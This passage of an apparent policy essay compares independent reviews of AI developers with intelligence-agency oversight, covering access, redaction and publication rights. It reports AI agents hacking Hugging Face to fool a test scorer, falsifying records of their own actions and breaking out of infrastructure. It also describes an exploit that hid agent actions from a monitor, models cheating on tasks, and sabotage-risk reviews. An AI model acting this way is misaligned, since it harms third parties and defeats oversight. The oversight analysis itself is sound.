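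The government ended Jarrett's inquiry by refusing clearances, whereas METR could continue its work with the other companies after a silent exit from one. But Jarrett could announce the refusal, while METR had promised in advance not to announce a departure. When a president briefs only eight members of Congress, the situation is closer to a silent exit, because the other members do not know that they are missing anything.

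METR also let the companies redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. It mentioned these redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective. Some colourful supporting detail was removed without a note.

METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as how hard to contest a redaction. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stood by its conclusions.

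That admission is less alarming than it sounds, because any careful author drops claims that are both weak and beside the point. The lack of comparisons seems the larger loss. A legislator or a customer would want to know if one of the four was doing much worse than the rest, and METR was in an unusually good position to tell them.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI publicly acknowledged on July 21 that its agents were responsible. Eight days later, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research were working in OpenAI's offices. Investigators with a legal mandate, such as Jarrett's, have waited far longer.

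OpenAI consented only to a narrow investigation. METR agreed to answer seven questions about the attack, such as which models took part, what they were told to do, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

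The list omitted three questions METR had proposed earlier: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope.

OpenAI also chose the dates for the review. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records the team reviewed came from July 7 or later. OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May and kept compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after July 13, but the investigators could not examine either activity.

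The original plan was for METR to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. During the visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 selected transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more, and a large batch of messages late on the final day. METR wrote in its draft that it could not reach confident conclusions from this material. On August 3 it proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if it could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without the broader set, saying that collecting everything would take substantially more time, and invited the team back for August 5 and 6.

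During that visit the team traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that had written them, to test how much it was missing. Most of those agents were absent from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the team back once more, for August 15 and 16, and supplied nearly 1,200 more transcripts chosen by a simple search. METR estimated that it ended up with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

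The negotiations over data are the best evidence in favour of the arrangement. The team could not compel OpenAI to hand over data, but it had the right to describe its scope and terms publicly, and it intended to write that most of the relevant transcripts were missing. That gave OpenAI a good reason to find them, though its staff may also have wanted a better report. A report based on the original two days would have used only a minority of the evidence.

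The team never had direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The precaution was presumably sensible, but OpenAI had imposed it and could have lifted it for a supervised experiment.

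OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the high-level scope and terms. It limited METR's public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained. It also gave several rounds of editorial feedback. METR worked with OpenAI on wording to describe the redactions, and stated at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before both reports came out on the same day. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings for its own account.

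Critics focused on the investigation's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days, why OpenAI had kept them away from the earlier break-outs and why they could not use the main model. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* story carried by The Indian Express, reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms.

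Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) discussed that report in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He asked whether the company had refused METR and Redwood any information they requested, and why it had provided data for such a short period. He also cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. He called for compulsory independent auditing, which he has proposed in a bill.

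The letter describes the data as covering a single week, which is a fair summary of what the team read, though not of the formal period. METR's timeline partly answers his first question, since OpenAI at first passed over the broader data but later supplied most of what the team asked for. The German website supports his larger point better than the letter's argument about dates does. METR had wanted to ask, among other things, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, but OpenAI had not agreed to that question. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation in a lawsuit, but it concerns the same question that the consent terms had excluded.

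METR defended the exercise as an "excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI for its forthcoming staff, unredacted transcripts and willingness to bring in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR and Redwood had corrected a widespread belief about the attack. The agents could already produce the answers to their test, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

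The terms did not stop the team from publishing that about 700 agents had joined an attack, or that some had learned to falsify records of their own actions. The account was independent, but it covered one episode whose boundaries the company had set, and the critics are right that those boundaries mattered.

### Payment, free computing and the next invitation

METR took no payment from developers, in line with its policy, but it used free credits for OpenAI's models that it estimated were worth about $400,000. It used the credits to study OpenAI's own data, so it gained little financially, but they show how much the work depended on the company's help.

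The three-person team could not read a thousand long transcripts in six days, so it gave most of the analysis to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised the limit on their use from 40 million to 400 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) a minute. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they had misled the investigators. Wijk told the *Times* that the analysis had been "very credulous". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited this as a reason not to regard the study as complete.

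Free model use affected the reliability of the work more than it affected the investigators' motives. A reviewer with its own money could have bought access to a rival's model, but it would have needed OpenAI's permission to run that model on confidential transcripts. An inspector general faces a milder version of this problem when an agency's own technicians have to retrieve the files.

Donor funding can end a reviewer's financial dependence on a developer, but the reviewer still needs to be invited back. METR acknowledged in a footnote that the investigators were aware of this need throughout, and that it influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They worried that a harsh experience might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. The public shares METR's interest in future access, and a reviewer that wins every argument over a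 redaction may never be given access to a company again.

An intelligence committee is in a somewhat different position. It also needs cooperation, and agencies can hinder it with slow or grudging answers, but they must still keep it informed after a scathing report. Its members' salaries come from public funds. Pressure of the kind METR described comes from the developer's freedom to refuse access, so it would remain even if the developer paid nothing, supplied nothing and behaved impeccably.

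Payment adds to the pressure, as in Anthropic's deal with Accenture, which is also its business partner. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic has said that funding standards are not settled, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

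A paid reviewer can still do honest work, as company auditors mostly do. But listed companies must have their accounts audited, so a company that dismisses one auditor has to find another. A developer that dislikes its reviewer may be able to do without one, unless the law makes review compulsory.

### What "employee-level" access has meant

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same. Companies feared that evaluators with such access might carry proprietary information to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

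OpenAI had already tried a limited form of the idea. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The company gave them access to code, documents and some technical staff, but escorted them on site and provided devices that "never left the premises". The researchers found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

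OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose the company's redactions in this exercise, although METR could do so in the overlapping Hugging Face investigation. The same reviewers were therefore working at the same company under two sets of rules. This could not easily happen to an intelligence committee, because its access does not depend on a new agreement for each inquiry.

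OpenAI's larger programme began on November 16 with four organisations. Its terms vary almost as much as its subjects:

| Reviewer at OpenAI | Time or stage | Subject | Main limit on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | Six days in July and August | The Hugging Face attack | Seven agreed questions and no use of the main model |
| METR and Redwood | July 21 to August 11 | Monitoring of internal agents | Escorts and company devices |
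| Apollo Research | Four months | Whether models covertly resist control | Conversations mainly with pre-approved staff |
| Transluce | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| METR | First phase | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |

Goodfire, the remaining organisation, studies the internal workings of models. It will publish some findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought this looked like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Mowshowitz also relayed a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire means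 it is not an ordinary outside reviewer.

Apollo Research published the most about its terms of access. Its contract lets OpenAI withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property, Mother Jones reported. The last ground resembles one that the National Security Act denies to agencies, which cannot withhold information from a congressional committee because it is too secret.

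Conversations with employees come with further conditions. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to an NPR story that HeadTopics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

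The attestation rule makes some sense, because an employee speaking informally can be mistaken about what the company does. The duty to bring in OpenAI before a serious conversation is worse, because an employee with a worrying story would probably not want to tell it to a reviewer who first had to notify the employer. Apollo's right to describe its limits would not help readers learn what that employee knew.

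Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also pointed out that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

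Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because it was voluntary and the partners were credible, but argued that it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, and he suspected that the company was retreating from Altman's pledge to these weaker commitments. He allowed that the pilots might eventually lead to what Altman had promised. He is right that the published terms fall short of the pledge, because an ordinary employee does not need a list of approved colleagues. Even employees cannot see everything, however, as OpenAI's lock on the Hugging Face model shows.

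The four pilots do include some procedures that earlier reviews lacked. OpenAI published protocols that cover how the parties agree on and revise the scope, how they resolve disputes, which conflicts of interest assessors must disclose, and cooling-off periods. Reviewers with an agreed way to dispute a refusal are in a better position than those who can only complain or withdraw.

Anthropic has gone further in its agreement with METR, though it has acknowledged that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access and reporting. Both companies' pledges remain voluntary, and OpenAI's pilots give Transluce six weeks and Apollo Research four months. When those periods end, OpenAI will only have to decide whether to offer another agreement, without having to expel anyone, refuse a clearance or defend itself in court.

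## What reviewers may publish

Reviewers who have seen secret information still have to get their reports past the officials or developers who own it, and who expect to read the draft before publication. U.S. law gives officials less freedom to change the draft than some AI contracts give developers.

### Frank Snepp's contract

When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its prior approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American evacuation of Saigon, without submitting it. The government sued him for breach of contract rather than prosecuting him, and for the purposes of the lawsuit it conceded that the book contained no classified information.

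In *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled against Snepp, six to three, without hearing oral argument. The majority reasoned that he had relied on his own judgement of what was harmless, when the CIA, with its broader knowledge, might have spotted a danger he had missed. It imposed a constructive trust on his earnings from his book, so he held the money for the government's benefit and had to hand over about $140,000. He also had to submit his future writing to the CIA for review. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the Court was punishing a man who had revealed no secrets. He would have judged Snepp's agreement with the CIA by the test of reasonableness that courts apply when an ordinary employer restricts what former staff may do.

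The state therefore controls a former insider's writing mainly through a contract, much like the ones AI reviewers sign. The First Amendment limits how the government can use such a contract, but it does not restrict private developers. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld another CIA officer's agreement, but allowed the agency to remove only classified information that was not already public, and expected it to respond within thirty days. An author who disagrees with the agency can go to court. Judges defer heavily to agencies on what is classified, but an agency has no right to remove a passage because it is unflattering or inaccurate.

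Officials can still hold up publication by delaying the review. John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted the manuscript of his memoir at the end of 2019. In April 2020, after many changes, the career official handling it concluded that it no longer contained classified information, but a political appointee at the White House then began a second review. Bolton went ahead with publication without the final approval letter. In June 2020 a judge refused to block the book because booksellers already had copies, though he thought Bolton had probably broken his agreement. The Justice Department dropped the case a year later.

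Staff of the Senate intelligence committee make a similar promise, agreeing in writing and under oath to follow its security rules even after they leave. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board sends its drafts to the agencies, which check them for classified details and factual errors, but no agency can veto its conclusions. Congress directed the board to publish as much as the protection of classified information allows. By the board's account, the government declassified more than a hundred facts for its 2014 report on section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies.

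### Powers that only legislators have

The Senate gave its intelligence committee a way to publish classified information even if the president objects. Under section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created the committee, members vote on whether disclosure would serve the public interest. The committee then notifies the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing, certifying that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If he does, the committee can refer the dispute to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes in open session without revealing the information. The Senate can release all, part or none of the material, or leave the final decision to the committee.

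The Senate has never overruled a president in this way. Even for its study of CIA interrogations, the committee voted in April 2014 to ask the executive branch to declassify the summary. When the redacted text came back in August, Dianne Feinstein refused to publish it, saying the deletions obscured key facts supporting the findings. Four more months of negotiation cut the redacted share from about 15% to about 7%. The administration knew the committee could publish by another route, which probably helped her, although the committee never had to use it.

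The House has a similar rule, which a party can use for its own benefit as easily as for the public's. In early 2018, the Republican majority on its intelligence committee voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump declassified it within days, despite the bureau's public warning that it omitted important facts. The committee then voted unanimously to release the Democrats' reply, but Trump objected, and the public got a redacted version about three weeks after the first memo.

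An individual senator can take the cruder route of disclosing secrets in Congress, because the Constitution provides that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in either chamber. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and put the rest into the record. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected him and an aide who had helped with the meeting, but not their arrangement with a private publisher, Beacon Press, to print the papers as a book. Senator Mark Udall relied on the same immunity in December 2014 when he described a secret internal CIA review in a floor speech. The clause shields members only from prosecutors and courts, so the Senate can still discipline its own members,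 up to expulsion.

No private review panel has the Senate's immunity for disclosures made in its proceedings or its power to release secrets by vote. If METR's staff read a developer's redacted evidence aloud at a public meeting, the developer could sue them, and they could not override a redaction by vote. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also lacks both powers, despite its legal mandate and cleared staff. Most official overseers are closer to METR in this respect than to the Senate.

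### OpenAI's right of approval

Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, a reviewer must submit its text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing. The reviewer keeps the right to use its own work for research and academic publication, or in some cases OpenAI owns the work and licenses that right back. The use must be non-commercial and must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written consent.

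The approval requirement applies even to a text that contains nothing confidential. Snepp had the same duty to submit, but the CIA could refuse him only on limited grounds and had to do so promptly. The OpenAI excerpt includes no grounds for refusal, no deadline and no appeal. OpenAI has explained that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which is sensible. But it could reject a draft because it was embarrassing, or never answer the reviewer, without breaching anything in the excerpt.

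The rules for released models are looser. OpenAI does not require confidentiality for results from public versions, and it has said that evaluators who test a deployed model independently may publish without its approval. These evaluators are about as free to publish as any other researcher with an account. Those who work with the company to get access to things such as early snapshots, raw reasoning traces and models without safeguards still need its approval.

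OpenAI's "comms and legal team" required review and approval of METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 because METR had received sensitive information. METR disclosed this in a note at the top of the report, which Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* reproduces, and added that it was not true of any other report on its website. METR had access to the model for four weeks before the release and could read its full reasoning traces. It estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take professionals about two hours and 17 minutes, and concluded that the model did not pose catastrophic risks through automated AI research, self-replication or sabotage.

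Lawyers can identify confidential information and engineers can correct mistakes, but it is less clear what communications staff contributed to either task. Many companies do send every public statement through them. The exception was repeated in June 2026, when the same two departments had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Approved reports have contained awkward results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites two of them as good practice. METR cut its estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could handle from about 13 hours to about six after finding that some successes came from cheating. Apollo Research found signs in 52% of one set of GPT-5.5's reasoning traces that the model suspected it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. OpenAI recommends that reports include the limits of the test, the budget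 and the checks for such problems, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The playbook does not cover who should approve publication, and it is impossible to tell from the approved reports how many drafts OpenAI turned down or how many authors never submitted one.

### How the developers' terms compare

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, compared how eight developers treated external evaluators. It relied partly on the companies' own survey answers.

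| Developer | Evaluators' right to publish, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Freely, for independent tests of a released model; with prior approval, for work before release |
| Google DeepMind | No right mentioned; company staff wrote up the results internally |
| xAI | After company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Freely, once the model is out |
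| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No information |

Permission to publish from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, adds little because anyone can download its models, though the company looks the most liberal. Permission to publish before a model's release matters much more because a finding could still change the company's plans, but none of the eight reported granting it without a review. Many findings first become public in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI let evaluators check its summaries for accuracy but made the final decision on what to include.

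The American entries went out of date within a year. Google and Meta both took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which no company could veto. Anthropic introduced three tiers of access in October 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by Channel NewsAsia. Reviewers in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and access much like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more freedom after its current review. Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, so only METR had its best terms.

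Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic fixed in advance the categories that it may redact. A reviewer can therefore argue that a particular cut falls outside the list. Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner reports to a regulator with the power to act, so the findings can have an effect without being published. METR has no such regulator behind it and depends much more on publication.

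### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Together they are the best record of how one developer's terms have worked in practice.

| Review | Anthropic's power over the text | Changes it made or required |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Publication review under an NDA | None |
| March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one passage |
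| May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions, minor edits |
| November 2026, with a companion assessment | Redaction of non-public information | Removal of most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first review concerned Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and the planned public version, and asked it to comment publicly on the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed what the redactions covered, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic.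 The redactions mostly concerned how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, and METR found them justified.

METR also asked Anthropic to summarise the hidden evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for both better algorithms and more computing power. Readers learned what kind of evidence supported the claim, but not the figure itself.

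METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the models. It could publish the list but not the answers. Anthropic had at first reported that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR was able to publish this correction, which nobody reading only the public report could have prompted. Anthropic made no changes to METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that the publication review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve METR's conclusions, but this would have been little help if Anthropic had changed its mind.

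For the second review, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five redacted passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticises some of the redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR said one of these contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had justified the fifth by public safety, and METR wanted the label to add that it also protected the company's operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. Readers of a redacted government report rarely get an outsider's opinion on whether officials gave the right reason for each redaction.

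Anthropic had a general veto over the text of this review, but could not have hidden that it took place, because METR could say publicly throughout that the review was under way. METR reworded only one passage, on changes in scale and training between two models, and said that the missing detail did not support any of its major conclusions.

METR (2026) published two versions of its review and recommended the first, which covers Anthropic's draft as METR originally received it. Anthropic then revised the draft, and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones from the second version. Publishing both versions preserved the record of what had needed correcting. This is good practice, but a developer with a veto could have refused it.

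The May 2026 review was a harder test of Anthropic's veto. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why METR thought this evidence inadequate. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "<50% chance" that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic followed up with five employees whose first answers implied a higher risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this miscount as a significant problem.

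Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it let METR publish all of this without redactions. That is evidence that a veto need not prevent criticism. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a finding that its models were dangerous, because METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion in each of the first three reviews. In May, METR agreed only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science during months of public use.

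In the fourth, lighter review, METR staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic kept its veto, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They said they had not changed any conclusion during the publication review and expected different terms in future.

Anthropic removed almost nothing while it had a veto, then removed a great deal from the assessment it could not veto. The increase in redactions does not by itself show that the company had become more secretive. A reviewer who sees little can often publish all of it, but by then METR had seen far more, including training data, the use of computing power and forecasts for future models, and much of this would interest a competitor.

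### What a redaction statement can tell a reader

METR's right to describe redactions has become more formal. By November 2026, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it had noted otherwise. Readers of such a statement learn that cuts exist and whether the reviewer thinks they matter. Without it, they might assume that a passage with little detail reflects weak research.

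Readers cannot judge the missing evidence. In its autumn assessment, METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. A sceptic who suspects that METR overlooked a bottleneck, perhaps a shortage of computing power, cannot check whether METR considered it properly.

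METR explained in its full notice, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. This is a more serious limitation than the removal of a number that everyone would read in the same way, because experts could disagree about the hidden evidence and an assurance that a reviewer was honest would not be enough for readers.

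A redaction statement covers only what the developer removed, not evidence the developer never provided or claims the reviewer left out in advance to avoid an argument. METR admitted in its Frontier Risk Report that it had left out some claims for this reason, but a less candid reviewer could do the same without saying so and still accurately state that nothing was redacted.

Reviewers also need permission to disclose redactions. In the summer 2026 study of OpenAI's monitoring, the reviewers could not independently disclose the company's redactions. If the contract's own terms are confidential, a reviewer may not even be able to explain why its report has no statement about redactions. Readers then cannot tell whether the developer redacted nothing, or redacted a lot and forbade the reviewer to mention it.

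The nearest government equivalent was Feinstein's complaint in August 2014 that the CIA's deletions obscured the evidence for her committee's findings. She could describe the problem publicly and refuse to publish until the administration relented. METR could also describe such a problem with Anthropic publicly, but withholding its report would have been a weaker threat, since a developer may be content if a critical review never appears.

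Automatic declassification might also help to check official secrecy, because it will usually let historians eventually compare an overseer's assurances with the documents. By contrast, the evidence behind METR's assessment has no release date.

### Epoch AI and the funding of FrontierMath

A contract can also keep a funding relationship secret. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but its agreement barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch then acknowledged the funding in its paper.

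Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that this was a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some of them back for independent checks.

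No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but the secrecy made the score harder to believe. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. Some observers thought this confirmed their suspicions, although Epoch had tested a different version of the model on a different selection of problems. If Epoch had been free to describe the arrangement in November, it could have explained its safeguards before there was a score to defend. Epoch was building a test, not reviewing OpenAI, but the same secrecy clause in a reviewer's contract would do more damage, because readers decide how far to trust a reviewer partly based on who paid.

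### The case for letting developers read drafts first

Developers' first argument is that outsiders make mistakes about systems they have studied for only a few weeks. METR's reviews show that a developer can correct these mistakes. In the March 2026 review, METR withdrew a criticism of Anthropic's analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused fewer safety-research tasks, after the company privately explained the cause. Anthropic also hurt its own case in these conversations by telling METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems. METR published this and added that other experiments might have flaws nobody had caught.

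Both exchanges depended on Anthropic seeing METR's criticisms before publication, but neither required a veto. A reviewer can send the developer a draft, consider its comments and still decide what to publish, as METR did with the Frontier Risk Report. If they still disagree about a fact, the developer can publish a reply. A veto for accuracy would let the developer settle factual disputes about itself, a power the CIA does not have over what its former officers publish.

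The security argument is stronger, and METR accepts much of it. In 2025 it called publication review a reasonable expectation, given how sensitive the shared material was. A reviewer who describes a gap in a monitoring system may not realise that an attacker could combine it with something already public. The Supreme Court made the same point about Snepp. But a developer can address this risk by removing the dangerous detail, using a list of categories agreed in advance.

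Cuts made to protect intellectual property are the hardest for reviewers to argue against. A lawsuit after publication may not restore a trade secret's value, so only a cut beforehand protects it fully. Reviewers may also work for several companies. Clubic reported that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR's embedded team for that reason, although it aims to share architectural details after internal approval when they are important enough. Yet these details can bear directly on a model's risks. In its balancing test, METR judges whether the public's interest outweighs the company's, but it can only publish its opinion, and the company decides what to cut.

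An agency head deciding whether to disclose information is supposed to consider the public interest. No general law requires a developer's managers to do the same, and they also have duties to the company and its investors. Some developers may do it well anyway. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets METR publish its conclusions about risk freely but allows Anthropic to cut the supporting evidence. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons, still needs approval to publish. The rule is stricter because careless detail could do particular harm in that field, but it also lets Anthropic withhold the conclusions along with the detail.

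## Leaks, penalties and deterrence

A secret can get out because a reviewer decides the public ought to know it, because someone is careless, or because a rival company or a foreign state steals it. The legal consequences vary widely, depending on whose secret it was and, for most criminal offences in this area, on what the person intended. A government analyst who leaks for reasons of conscience risks years in prison, while a reviewer who leaks a developer's secret for the same reasons may have committed no federal crime.

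### Offences and maximum terms

The Espionage Act of 1917 predates the modern classification system, and its main provisions protect "information relating to the national defense" without mentioning classified information. Courts generally require that the government held the information closely and that disclosure could harm the country, and prosecutors use a classification marking as evidence of both. Congress later added narrower offences for classified material, and in 1996 it made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime.

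| Section of 18 U.S.C. | Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 793(d) and (e) | Wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, or wilfully keeping it | 10 years |
| 793(f) | Letting such information be lost or removed through gross negligence | 10 years |
| 794 | Passing it to a foreign government | Life, or death in some cases |
| 798 | Disclosing classified information about codes or intercepted communications | 10 years |
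| 1924 | Removing classified documents to keep them somewhere unauthorised | 5 years |
| 1831 | Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| 1832 | Stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner | 10 years |

The maximum sentence applies to each count. In January 2026 a grand jury charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, with five counts of sending classified information to a *Washington Post* reporter and one count of keeping it, so he faced a theoretical maximum of sixty years. Prosecutors said he had told investigators that he was angry about "recent government activity" (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*).

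Neither anger at the government nor concern for the public is a defence to these charges. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a naval intelligence analyst who had given satellite photographs of a Soviet shipyard to a British magazine. The court rejected his argument that Congress had meant the Act only for spies. Judges have since generally stopped defendants from arguing to a jury that a leak served the public, though motive can matter at sentencing.

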